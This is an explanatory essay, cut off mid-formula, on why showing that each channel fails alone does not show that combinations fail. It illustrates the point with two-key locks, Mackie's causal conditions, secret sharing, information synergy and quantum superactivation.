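# Why ruling out each channel separately does not rule out a combination of channels

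## What does it mean to rule out a set rather than its members?

People often decide whether something can happen by listing the ways it might come about and checking them one at a time, as an engineer does with a machine's components or a doctor with a patient's symptoms. Showing that no item on the list could bring it about alone does not show that it cannot happen, because several items might bring it about together. The difference between ruling out each item and ruling out their combinations is a topic in logic and in epistemology, the study of what counts as good grounds for a belief.

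Suppose a box opens only while two different keys are turned at once. Someone turns the first key alone, then the second alone, and the lid stays shut each time. Both trials were fair and their results are correct, but the box still opens when the keys are turned together.

A few terms help in stating what went wrong. A *channel* is any route, tool, cause or piece of evidence by which an effect might come about. (Information theorists use the word for a line that carries messages, and "communication channel" is the term for that narrower thing.) The *capability* is the effect whose possibility is in question, which for the box is getting it open. A *composable set* is a group of channels that somebody can in fact use together, in some order or arrangement. One channel by itself counts as a composable set with a single member. There are then two claims that a person might make about a list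 of channels:

- *Individual insufficiency*: for every channel *i*, {*i*} fails.
- *Set insufficiency*: for every composable set *S*, *S* fails.

Let *C* be the collection of channels and *K* the family of composable sets, and let *f*(*S*) be 1 if the set *S* produces the capability and 0 if it does not. Individual insufficiency means that *f*({*i*}) = 0 for all *i* in *C*, and set insufficiency means that *f*(*S*) = 0 for all *S* in *K*. Set insufficiency implies individual insufficiency, since every {*i*} is in *K*. The reverse does not hold, because two channels *a* and *b* can have *f*({*a*}) = *f*({*b*}) = 0 but *f*({*a*, *b*}) = 1, as in the box.

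Set insufficiency covers only composable combinations. Suppose the two keys would open the box together, but they are in vaults in different cities and neither can be moved. The pair is then not composable, so set insufficiency is true of the box. Somebody who asserts set insufficiency may therefore be relying on the fact that the combination fails when people try it, or on the fact that nobody can put it together. In the second case, the claim stops being true once somebody brings the keys together.

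### True of each, true of the group

Part of the trouble is grammatical. "The keys do not open the box" can mean that neither key opens it or that the two together do not. Logicians separate these readings by whether the predicate is distributive or collective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) defines a predicate as *distributive* if it is analytic (true by the meanings of the words alone) that it holds of some things exactly when it holds of each of them. "Is on the table" is distributive, because some apples are on the table exactly when each apple is. Any other predicate is *collective*, such as the encyclopedia's example "form a circle", since a dozen children can form a circle although no one child does. McKay (2006) gives further examples, such as people who surround a building or who are fifty in number.

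"Is insufficient when used alone" is distributive by construction. "Open the box" is collective, and so is "fail to open the box" when the keys as a group are its subject. Someone who tries the keys one at a time and then concludes that they fail to open the box has established the distributive statement but asserted the collective one, often in the same words. The collective conclusion can still be true, as it would be with two broken keys, but the meanings of the words do not guarantee it. Any guarantee would have to come from some fact about locks.

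Textbooks would call this slip the *fallacy of composition*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. Mill, in *A System of Logic*, treated composition and its reverse, division, as forms of ambiguity, in which a term has its distributive sense in the premises and its collective sense in the conclusion, or the reverse. He drew heavily on Archbishop Richard Whately, who thought people make the mistake partly because they attend to many particulars one at a time and then act on what they saw. Whately's example is a spendthrift who can afford each expense separately but forgets that all of them together will ruin him. Mill added a drinker whom no single act of intemperance seriously harms. He also gave an example with the same form that concerns evidence rather than causes, in which a sick person reasons that because no one symptom proves a fatal disease,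 all of them together do not prove it either.

If an effect would survive the removal of any one member of a group, it does not follow that it would survive the removal of all of them. Mill also gives an example of this. He accepts that somebody else would have reached America if Columbus had never lived, and that somebody else would have found the law of gravitation if Newton had never lived. But he does not conclude that the world could do without great men, because the somebody else would in all probability have been another person with the qualities of Columbus or Newton.

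"Fallacy of composition" is a loose label, however. Finocchiaro (2014), in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, found that writers tend to confuse three notions under it: shifting from a distributive to a collective use of a term, transferring a property from the parts of a thing to the whole, and transferring a property from the members of a group to the group. He illustrates the first with the logician Irving Copi's example of arguing that all buses together use more gasoline than all cars together because one bus uses more than one car. The inference about channels is mainly of this first kind.

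Writers on logic disagree about how often people commit the fallacy. Whately thought no fallacy was more common, but Howard Kahane's 1973 textbook, which Finocchiaro quotes, calls nontrivial real-life examples "unusual". Finocchiaro searched for examples and found three historically important arguments, one of them a step in the argument that the universe must have a designer, but he was still not sure the error was common. It seems fair to ask anyone who alleges the mistake to point to an actual argument that contains it.

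The inference is tempting partly because it works for many properties. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *The fallacies of composition and division* gives two conditions for a property to pass from parts to whole. The property must be absolute, meaning that one can tell whether a thing has it without comparing the thing to a standard, and it must not depend on how the parts fit together. "Wooden" meets both conditions. "Small" is relative, so a plate of small peas need not hold a small quantity of peas. "Poisonous" depends on structure, because sodium and chlorine are both deadly but the compound they form is table salt. Finocchiaro cautions that the two conditions are at best necessary, so a property that meets both may still fail to carry over.

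Whether a group of things can bring about an effect clearly depends on the group's structure. Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy* gives the example closest to one-at-a-time testing, the argument that a machine should be in perfect working order because every piece of it was new and passed inspection at the factory.

### The house fire

The box was designed so that one key would not be enough, but ordinary causes behave in much the same way. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) builds an account of causation on this fact. Its example is a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The experts do not mean that the short-circuit was necessary or sufficient for the fire. An overturned oil stove could also have started one, and the short-circuit would have burned nothing without flammable material nearby, or with an efficient sprinkler in the right spot. The short-circuit,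 the flammable material, the absence of a sprinkler, and no doubt other conditions together guaranteed the fire.

If a group like this contains nothing redundant, Mackie calls it a minimal sufficient condition, a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Konrad Marc-Wogau. A *minimal sufficient set* of channels produces the capability, but stops producing it if any one channel is removed. There may be several such sets for the same result. Mackie lists them as "ABC or DEF or GHI", and so on, where each group of letters is one complete way for the house to catch fire.

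The short-circuit is then an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The initials of those words give the name *INUS condition*, which D. G. Stove suggested to Mackie. Mackie calls a factor A an INUS condition of a result P exactly when, for some X and Y, "AX or Y" is both necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. X is the rest of A's group, and Y covers all the other groups. Mackie acknowledges that "necessary part" is slightly too strong, because some other condition K might combine with X just as well as A does. The definition requires only that X not be sufficient without A or a substitute for it.

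Being insufficient alone is thus part of the definition. An investigator who cleared every factor that could not have burned the house by itself would clear the short-circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler, and would find no cause for the fire. For channels, individual insufficiency means that no entry on Mackie's list is one letter long, while set insufficiency means that the list has no entries, at least among the combinations that anyone can assemble.

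Another of Mackie's examples is even closer to the box. A cricket team's wicket-keeper, the fielder who stands behind the batsman, is also a good batsman. He is hurt during a match, so he does not bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. The team loses, though it would have won if he had both batted and taken the catch. Either misfortune alone was enough to lose the match. A coach who imagined correcting each one separately would find that the team still lost, and might conclude that neither had mattered. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the University of Notre Dame's *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* list it among the problems for Mackie's later proposal that a cause is something without which, in the circumstances, the effect would not have occurred.

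Whether a channel is sufficient "alone" depends on the background, which any trial of a single channel holds fixed. Even a key that opens a box "alone" needs a hand to turn it. Mackie's notion of a *causal field*, which he took from John Anderson, helps explain this dependence. The question "What causes influenza?" has one answer if the field is human beings in general and another if it is human beings in places where the virus is already present. Similarly, if a box needs two keys and the second is already in place and turned, the first opens it "alone". "Channel *i* fails" therefore means that channel *i* fails against a particular background. A channel correctly ruled out last year may be sufficient now because the background has since come to include what it lacked.

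### Contributing nothing and contributing too little

A channel can fail alone in a stronger sense, by making no progress toward the capability, or in a weaker sense, by making some progress but not enough. Let *v*(*S*) be how far a set *S* of channels gets toward the capability, with *v* = 0 for the empty set, and say that *S* succeeds when *v*(*S*) reaches some threshold *t*. Turning one key in the two-key box does not move the lid, so *v*({*i*}) = 0. One person pushing a broken-down van that needs three people supplies only part of the force required, so *v*({*i*}) is above 0 and below *t*.

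Simple addition is enough to produce the weaker kind of failure. Suppose the threshold is 10 and each of three channels contributes 4. One channel gives 4 and any pair gives 8, so both fall short, but all three together give 12. Someone who had learned from the box example to test every pair would still miss the combination that reaches the threshold.

Aristotle made this observation in the *Politics*, where he warned that small breaches of the law ruin a state in the way that small expenses eat up a fortune. He thought people do not notice the expense because it does not come all at once, and he named the fallacy behind this: "if each part is little, then the whole is little". In van Eemeren and Grootendorst's terms, the inference fails because "little" is relative, and the standard for one payment is not the standard for a year of them. With the two keys, it fails because the result depends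 on structure. Each key achieves nothing alone, so whatever opens the box has to come from the *interaction*, the part of a set's effect that its smaller subsets do not account for.

The difference affects what a person can learn from a failed trial. If the trial records only success or failure, trying one key looks the same as having one person push the van, because both fail. A gauge on the van would register each push, which gives some warning that several people together might move it. No gauge on the lid of the box would help, because it would read zero until both keys were in.

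A reading of zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. Compare the key with a blank strip of metal. Adding the strip to any set leaves the result unchanged, so *v*(*S* with *i* added) = *v*(*S*) for every *S*. If every channel on a list were a blank in this sense, set insufficiency would follow, since one could build any set a member at a time and the value would stay at zero. The key also scores zero alone, but adding it to a set that already contains the other key raises the value above zero. Trials of one channel at a time cannot distinguish the key from the blank, because the key does nothing only when the other key is not in use.

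### How many sets single trials leave open

Ten channels form 10 singles, 45 pairs and 120 triples. Each channel is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, including the empty one. Testing each channel alone covers ten of the 1,023 non-empty sets, or just under 1 per cent, and leaves 1,013 sets of two or more channels untested. With twenty channels, it leaves 1,048,555 untested.

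Order may also matter, as when one tool has to remove a panel before another can reach behind it. There are 9,864,090 possible sequences of two or more of the ten channels, without repeats.

These figures are upper bounds, because some combinations will not be composable, and because if the capability is *monotone*, meaning that adding a channel never destroys it, the failure of a large set also rules out the smaller sets inside it. Not every effect is monotone, as table salt shows. Still, the number of untested sets does not show how many of them would succeed. The two-key box had only one untested set, and that set worked.

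### Many unlikely routes

Even when channels don't act in combination, a result can be much more likely than any single channel is to produce it. People miss this when they find each channel unlikely to work and conclude that the result is unlikely too. Suppose there are ten channels, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of producing the result. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the chance that at least one works is about 40 per cent.

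Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), quoted in Farnam Street's *Mental Model*, describes the same arithmetic for breakdowns. A nuclear reactor or a human body malfunctions if any essential component fails, so with many components the overall chance of failure can be high even when each one is very reliable. Farnam Street connects people's tendency to underestimate such chances with optimism about the cost and schedule of projects.

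In these cases, any route that works does so without help from another. The premise also differs, because each route is *unlikely* to work, whereas individual insufficiency means that each route *fails* by itself. If all ten chances were exactly zero, the chance that some route works by itself would also be zero, and adding more such routes would not change that. The two keys always open the box together, even though neither has any chance of opening it alone.

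The 40 per cent figure also assumes that the routes are independent. If either all ten work or none do, the chance stays at 5 per cent, and if no two can ever work at once, it rises to 50. A risk assessor can correct for any of this by handling the ten probabilities properly, without new trials. But those probabilities carry no information about combinations of routes, so an assessor with the right total for the routes taken singly would still have no estimate for any of the 45 pairs.

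## How can parts that fail alone succeed together?

Two channels that fail separately can succeed together through any of the five mechanisms described below, and more than one may be at work in the same case. The mechanisms differ in how much testing one channel alone would reveal about what it could do in combination with another.

### Joint requirements

In the two-key box, the capability has two requirements and each key meets one. Ordinary causes often work this way. *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence* (Novick and Cheng, 2004) gives the example of a struck match, which lights only if oxygen is present and the match is combustible. A rule that makes something available only when two or more other things are all present is a *conjunctive rule*, and people build such rules into bank vaults, legal procedures and AI systems.

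*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) quotes a larger case from a textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens if and only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks and keys, the smallest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

For every group of five scientists, there must be a lock that none of them can open but any other scientist can. Two different groups of five cannot share such a lock, because together they include at least six people, and none of them could open it. There are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, so there are 462 locks. Each scientist needs a key for each of the 252 groups that leave him out.

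One scientist alone can therefore open 252 of the 462 locks, two can open 378, and five can open 461. The cabinet stays shut in all these cases, even though a lone scientist can open more than half the locks. A sixth scientist adds only the one remaining lock, which opens the cabinet.

### Accumulation past a threshold

The scientists' keys are all different, but channels can also add up when they supply the same thing, as the people pushing the van do. Shamir describes a company that needs three shares of a digital signing key to sign a cheque. The president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can therefore sign alone. No vice-president or executive can, but a vice-president and an executive together have enough shares, as do three executives.

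Suppose there are one vice-president and three executives. All four fail alone. Of the six pairs, the three that include the vice-president succeed and the three pairs of executives fail. An auditor who happened to test two executives together might decide that pairs were safe.

Contributions add up only if the earlier ones still count when the later ones arrive. Shamir points out that the company can issue a new set of shares from time to time without changing the signing key. Shares from different sets do not combine, so a thief who steals one share from each of three sets cannot sign, although three shares from the same set would be enough.

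### Information that exists only in the relation between parts

A message can be divided into two pieces so that neither piece contains any of it, unlike a torn letter, where each piece has some of the words.

The one-time pad, an encryption method, does this with single bits. Let M be the message bit and R a random bit from a fair coin toss. Let C be the *exclusive-or* of M and R, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. One party holds R and another holds C.

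| M | R | C = M exclusive-or R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Information theorists measure what one thing reveals about another by *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the second thing that comes from knowing the first. The unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. R carries 0 bits about M, because the coin toss had nothing to do with the message. C also carries 0 bits about M. Whatever M is, the coin makes C come out as 0 half the time and as 1 half the time, so seeing C does not change the odds on M. But anyone who has both can take the exclusive-or of C and R and recover M exactly. If M was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the two holdings together carry 1 bit about it. (This concerns what the holdings reveal, which is a separate matter from the capacity of any communication channel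 that delivers them.)

The zeros are exact only if the coin is fair. If R comes out as 1 nine times in ten, C is usually the opposite of M, and C alone then carries about 0.53 bits of information about M.

They also hold only if the coin is used once. Suppose someone encrypts two message bits with the same R, producing C₁ and C₂. Each still carries 0 bits about its own message. But the exclusive-or of C₁ and C₂ equals the exclusive-or of the two messages, because R cancels out. An eavesdropper with both encrypted bits therefore learns whether the messages agree, without seeing R. Someone who checked each encrypted bit separately and kept R secret would miss this leak.

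Shamir's secret sharing extends the idea to any number of parties. It depends on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. The arithmetic is *modulo* a prime number, here 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 10 and gets 3. The line is then 7 + 3*x*. Its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, which are 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11. The shares are the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

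For someone who holds only the share (1, 10), each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, and a secret of 10 would require a slope of 0. The dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so all eleven secrets remain as likely as they were before. Someone who also holds (2, 2) can subtract to find the slope, since 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The secret is therefore 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs of shares give 7 in the same way.

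To require *k* shares instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Shamir proves that *k* − 1 shares still leave every possible secret equally likely. With ten shares and *k* = 10, each of the 1,022 smaller non-empty sets carries exactly 0 bits of information about the secret. An investigator who tested single shares, then pairs, then triples would see no progress, even on reaching nine shares. In the scientists' cabinet, by contrast, five people can open all but one of the locks.

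### Removing an obstacle

Some channels contribute only by disabling whatever stops another channel. Suppose a patient needs 50 milligrams of a drug in the blood. One pill contains 100 milligrams, but an enzyme in the gut destroys 90 of them, so the pill delivers only 10. A second pill contains none of the drug and only disables the enzyme. Neither pill is enough alone, but together they deliver 100 milligrams.

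The second pill has no effect on the illness by itself, so researchers who tested it alone could easily conclude that it has no role in treatment. It acts on the enzyme, which they would have no reason to measure in that trial. The first pill alone at least delivers a measurable 10 milligrams. Five of those pills would also deliver the 50 milligrams the patient needs, so adding more of one part can sometimes overcome an obstacle without removing it.

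Influenza is a similar case. Novick and Cheng observe that the virus alone typically doesn't make someone ill, and neither does low resistance alone. Researchers who tested the virus on healthy volunteers might rule it out as a cause of illness, even though it would make people with weaker resistance ill.

An investigator may never list channels of this type as candidates to check. Novick and Cheng reserve the word "cause" for the presence of something. In their terms, nicotine prevents withdrawal symptoms, and its absence merely fails to prevent them. This convention is reasonable, but an investigator who lists only things that produce the effect will leave out anything that contributes only by removing a preventer.

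### Order and arrangement

Even when all the right channels are in use, the result can depend on their order. Suppose an appeal has raised £100 and needs £300. A foundation has offered to double the balance once, and a donor has offered £60. The foundation alone would bring the balance to £200, and the donor alone would bring it to £160. If the foundation pays first, the balance rises to £200 and then £260, and the appeal fails. If the donor pays first, it rises to £160 and then £320, and the appeal succeeds.

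Arrangement in space can matter in the same way. Two three-metre ladders side by side do not reach a window 4.5 metres up, but lashed end to end with a metre of overlap, they reach five metres.

In these cases, even a failed trial of the full set is weaker evidence that the set fails. Someone who saw the appeal fail with both gifts might conclude that the pair was insufficient, but they saw only one of the two possible orders. A set of ten channels has 3,628,800 orders. When order matters, a composable set fails only if it fails in every order and arrangement that people could actually use.

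### A measure of interaction

A measure of interaction makes it possible to compare the mechanisms. Let *v*(*S*) again be the value of a set *S*, and set order aside for the moment. The idea is to write *v*(*S*) as a sum of terms, one for each subset *T* of *S*:

*v*(*S*) = Σ *d*(*T*), over all subsets *T* of *S*.

The term *d*(*T*) is what the members of *T* add as a group, beyond what the smaller groups inside *T* already add. Dehez (2017), in *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values*, traces these terms, known as *Harsanyi dividends*, to Harsanyi's 1959 work on cooperative games, in which groups of players earn something together and have to divide it. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) gives their other name, the *Möbius transform* of *v*.

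For a single channel, *d*({*a*}) = *v*({*a*}). For a pair, subtract what the members achieve separately:

*d*({*a*, *b*}) = *v*({*a*, *b*}) − *v*({*a*}) − *v*({*b*}).

For larger sets the signs alternate. The general formula, which appears in Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, is

*d*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*K*|) *v*(*K*), over all subsets *K* of *T*,

where |*T*| is the number of channels in *T*.

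Suppose a capability needs any two of three channels, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Each channel alone has value 0, so its term is 0. Each pair has value 1, so its term is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The triple also has value 1, so its term is 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. This term is negative because the three pairs together add 3 and the capability is worth only 1, not because the third channel interferes. The table compares this capability with two others.

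| What the capability needs | Each single | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Any two of the three | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On this scale, individual insufficiency means only that every entry in the column for singles is 0. Three channels also form four larger sets, the three pairs and the triple. Each of these may succeed or fail, which makes 16 possible patterns. All 16 are consistent with three failed trials of single channels, and set insufficiency is only one of them (if all the larger sets are composable). If the capability is monotone, only 9 patterns remain, because a successful pair then guarantees a successful triple.

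Game theorists call a channel like the blank strip of metal a *null* player. If every set is composable, every term that includes a null channel is 0, whereas the pair term for the two keys is 1.

The terms also depend on what *v* measures. The three channels that each contribute 4 towards a threshold of 10 have no interaction if *v* is the amount contributed, because each single term is 4 and all the others are 0. If *v* is success or failure, they have only a three-way interaction, because the singles and pairs score 0 and the triple scores 1, as in the bottom row of the table. So finding no interaction on a graded scale does not guarantee that the set will stay below a threshold.

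A nonzero pair term does not show that two channels interact. Novick and Cheng imagine two causes that work independently, one producing an effect in two-thirds of cases and the other in one-third. With both present, the chance that neither produces it is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the effect occurs in 7/9 of cases. The pair term is 7/9 − 2/3 − 1/3 = −2/9. It is negative because the causes overlap, since in some cases either one would have produced the effect. A common statistical measure of interaction is calculated the same way, and would suggest that the causes interfere with each other even though they are independent. Novick and Cheng argue that the observed rate should instead be compared with the 7/9 that independent causes would produce.

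A further problem with purely observational data is that a combination can predict an effect without causing it. Novick and Cheng give the example of flattened snakes on a road, which turn up mostly when daffodils are in bloom and the morning school bell is ringing. The combination predicts the flattened snakes much better than either sign does alone, but it doesn't kill them. It indicates a spring morning, when snakes like to lie on warm asphalt.

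Jansma (2024), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, shows that measures of interaction in genetics, physics and several other fields come from the same calculation, applied to different choices of parts. The whole can be a set, an ordered list or a network, so the calculation can be applied to cases such as the charity appeal. More generally, Jansma argues that the choice of parts determines which interactions the calculation finds, and that this choice has to come from knowledge of the system.

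### Synergy and the dispute over measuring it

Mutual information can serve as *v*. For the one-time pad, *v* is 0 for R, 0 for C and 1 for both, so the pair term is 1 bit. But two sources of information can overlap as well as combine, and a single number for the pair mixes the two effects. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two letters. A reader needs both letters to get the message if one is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, but needs only one if both contain the same plain message.

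Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed *partial information decomposition* to separate these effects. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into four amounts. *Redundant* information is available from either source. Each source may also have *unique* information, which the other lacks. *Synergy* is available only from the two together, as with exclusive-or. The four amounts have to satisfy three equations:

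- information from source 1 = redundant + unique to source 1
- information from source 2 = redundant + unique to source 2
- information from both = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergy

So the pair term equals synergy minus redundancy, and a negative value can hide synergy. Williams and Beer give an example in which a target is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. One source reveals whether it is 2 and the other reveals whether it is 1, so only someone with both can be sure when it is 0. Each source carries about 0.92 bits, and both together carry 1.58, so the pair term is about −0.25. On their measure, this consists of a third of a bit of synergy minus about 0.58 bits of redundancy.

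With two sources, there are four unknown amounts but only three equations. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the equations do not determine the amounts, and that the shortfall grows with the number of sources. With three sources, there are 18 amounts and 7 equations. Determining the amounts requires an added definition, usually of redundancy.

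Williams and Beer defined redundancy as the least that any source reveals about each outcome of the target, averaged over the outcomes. Critics soon found a case in which this seems wrong, where the sources are two independent coin tosses and the target is the pair of results. Each source reveals one bit about the target, and since the tosses are unrelated, one would expect no redundancy and no synergy. Their definition gives one bit of redundancy because the two sources reveal the same *amount*, though about different things. The equations then force one bit of synergy as well. Whether these two sources have any synergy therefore depends on how redundancy is defined.

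Researchers have since proposed many alternatives. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 measures and report no consensus on which is best. They checked each measure against a list of desirable properties and found that none has them all, partly because some of the properties contradict one another.

One of these contradictions needs only the two coin tosses and concerns the *chain rule*, by which the information about a two-part target is the information about one part plus the information about the other part once the first is known. Ordinary mutual information obeys this rule. Let the target consist of the first toss and a bit Z, the exclusive-or of both tosses, and add up the redundancy one part at a time. If we start with Z, the redundancy is 0 because neither toss alone gives any information about it. Once Z is known, either toss determines the first toss, so the redundancy is 1 bit.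 If we start with the first toss, the redundancy is 0 because the second toss gives no information about it. Once the first toss is known, it gives no further information about Z, so the redundancy is again 0. The total is 1 bit in the first order and 0 in the second. Liardi and colleagues conclude that no measure can satisfy both the chain rule and Williams and Beer's original conditions. Matthias and colleagues prove a closely related result, that the chain rule cannot hold if no amount may be negative and relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.

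Three sources cause further problems. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that one well-regarded division for two sources does not extend to more sources without negative amounts. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, examine three bits related as M, R and C are, with M also a fair coin toss. Any two of the bits determine the third, but no single bit reveals anything about another. Each bit is therefore the target of one bit of synergy from the other two, which makes three bits of synergy in a system that contains only two bits of information. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that the framework is at fault, because it assumes that the parts add up to the whole. Liardi and colleagues are less sure, and point out that a proof of the inconsistency by Lyu and co-authors tacitly assumes that no amount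 is negative, whereas some researchers accept negative amounts and interpret them as misinformation.

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems that differ in total information, even though any decomposition of this type that meets certain basic conditions assigns them the same amounts. It concludes that detecting synergy requires looking at the system as a whole. The argument covers only one family of decompositions, so it does not show that every way of dividing up information must fail.

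Much of this dispute disappears when each source alone carries no information about the target. If no amount may be negative, the first two equations make the redundant and unique amounts all 0, so the synergy equals all the information the pair carries. Every measure without negative amounts must therefore assign the one-time pad 1 bit of synergy. The measures start to disagree when the sources carry some information separately, as the two coin tosses do. Even then, they disagree only about how to divide the total, which is ordinary mutual information and can be calculated from the joint probabilities of the sources and the target.

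## Can two channels with no capacity carry a message?

Mutual information is also the basis of the standard measure of how much a noisy line can carry. A *communication channel* is a line that turns each input into an output with certain probabilities, such as a telegraph wire that flips one bit in ten. A sender can protect a message by repeating bits, or by using a cleverer code, but each use of the wire then carries less of the message. The wire's *capacity* is the highest number of message bits per use that a sender can get through with a chance of error that shrinks to zero as the number of uses grows. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that it equals

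*C* = max *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *X* is the input, *Y* is the output, and the maximum is over how often the sender uses each input. The wire that flips one bit in ten has a capacity of about 0.53 bits per use. A wire that flips half of all bits has a capacity of 0, because its output has nothing to do with its input.

### Two useless wires

Two classical channels with independent noise and zero capacity still have zero capacity when used together. Smith and Yard (2008), in *Quantum Communication With Zero-Capacity Channels*, give the general rule that two such channels with capacities *C*₁ and *C*₂ have a joint capacity of exactly *C*₁ + *C*₂. This property, called *additivity*, is one of several conditions that make it valid to rule out a combination by ruling out each part.

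The proof is short. Let *H* stand for entropy, the uncertainty about something in bits, and read the upright bar as "given". The information that both outputs carry about both inputs is

*I*(*X*₁*X*₂; *Y*₁*Y*₂) = *H*(*Y*₁*Y*₂) − *H*(*Y*₁*Y*₂ | *X*₁*X*₂).

The first term on the right is at most *H*(*Y*₁) + *H*(*Y*₂), since the uncertainty about two things together cannot exceed the sum of the separate uncertainties. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the inputs are fixed, which comes only from noise. If the noise on one wire is independent of the noise on the other, this term equals *H*(*Y*₁ | *X*₁) + *H*(*Y*₂ | *X*₂). The difference is therefore at most *I*(*X*₁; *Y*₁) + *I*(*X*₂; *Y*₂), which is at most *C*₁ + *C*₂. This bound holds however the sender coordinates the two inputs. The sender can reach it by using each wire separately, so the capacity of the pair equals *C*₁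 + *C*₂.

Independence affects only the second term. If one fair coin toss determines whether both wires flip their bits or neither does, each wire alone still has a capacity of 0. But a sender can put the message on the first wire and a 0 on the second, which recreates the one-time pad, with the second wire delivering the key. The noise on the two wires now contains one bit of uncertainty instead of two, so the joint capacity is 1 bit.

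### Sending a quantum state

A *qubit* is the smallest unit of quantum information, such as the polarization of a single photon. It can be in a state called 0, a state called 1, or a *superposition* of both. Two qubits can also be *entangled*, meaning the pair has a definite state although neither qubit has one by itself. Sending a qubit faithfully means delivering its state undisturbed, including any entanglement with a qubit the sender keeps.

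The *quantum capacity* of a channel is the number of qubits per use that a sender can transmit reliably over many uses. Physicists model the noise as an interaction between the qubits and an environment that neither sender nor receiver controls. How much the receiver can recover depends on how much information leaks into that environment. *Coherent information*, the quantum counterpart of mutual information, is the entropy of the receiver's system minus the entropy of the environment. It roughly measures how much more information reaches the receiver than the environment.

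Shannon's formula requires a calculation for only one use of a channel. The quantum formula requires the best coherent information for *n* uses together, divided by *n*, in the limit of large *n*. Several uses together can do better than the single-use result predicts, so a single-use result of zero does not guarantee that the capacity is zero. Smith and Yard noted that nobody had a general method for deciding whether a given channel can send any quantum information.

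However, physicists can prove that some channels have zero capacity. One is the 50 per cent *erasure channel*, which delivers the input half the time and otherwise gives the receiver an error signal. A sender can easily get a classical bit through by repeating it. If she sends ten copies, the channel erases all of them only about once in a thousand attempts. She cannot do the same with an unknown qubit, because the *no-cloning theorem* rules out copying it.

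The same theorem shows that no other code would work. Whatever the receiver loses goes to the environment, so the environment receives the input as often as the receiver does. If some code let the receiver recover the qubits reliably, anyone holding the environment could recover them with the same procedure. That would produce two copies of an unknown quantum state, which is impossible.

### A channel that carries secrets but not qubits

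The second channel in Smith and Yard's pair is a *private Horodecki channel*. It can produce only a weak kind of entanglement between sender and receiver. Sending qubits requires a stronger kind, which they cannot extract from the weak kind even with unlimited classical communication, so the channel's quantum capacity is zero. It can still carry classical bits that stay secret from an eavesdropper with access to the channel's whole environment. The highest rate at which it can carry such bits is its *private capacity*.

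Oppenheim (2010), in *For quantum information, two wrongs can make a right*, explains this with a simplified version in which the channel leaves the sender, Alice, and the receiver, Bob, with one of two kinds of strongly entangled qubit pair, with equal probability. The two kinds differ only in a sign, called the phase. Alice and Bob could use either kind to send quantum states if they knew which one they had. If they don't know, the pair is no better than two matching classical bits, which they could have arranged by telephone.

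The channel also supplies a flag that identifies the pair, but gives half of the flag to Alice and half to Bob. The flag can be chosen so that Bob could read it perfectly if he held both halves, but he and Alice can hardly read it in separate laboratories. Alice and Bob can still measure their qubits and get the same random bit, whichever pair they have. An eavesdropper might know which pair it is, but not whether they both got 0 or both got 1, so Alice and Bob can use the bit as a secret key. The quantum capacity of this version can be made as close to zero as one likes, and adding a little noise makes it exactly zero.

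### How the pair works

Alice sends her half of the flag to Bob through the erasure channel. Half the time it arrives, and Bob combines the halves, reads the flag and corrects the phase if necessary. When it doesn't arrive, the pair still has the desired phase half the time by chance. Alice and Bob therefore end up with the desired pair three-quarters of the time, instead of half. Bob also knows which pairs he can trust, because the erasure channel signals an error when it fails. Oppenheim observes that this is enough for a positive quantum capacity.

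Each channel in the pair removes an obstacle for the other. The private channel creates entanglement but leaves its phase unknown, and the erasure channel delivers what Bob needs to identify the phase. Physicists call this effect *superactivation*. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Quantum capacity amplification via privacy*, describe it more generally as recycling, in which a second channel uses some of the information that leaks to the environment and would otherwise be useless for quantum communication.

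Smith and Yard prove an inequality that covers every such case. If *P*(*N*) is the private capacity of a channel *N*, and *A* is a suitable *symmetric* channel, meaning one that treats receiver and environment alike, then

½ *P*(*N*) ≤ *Q*(*N* with *A*),

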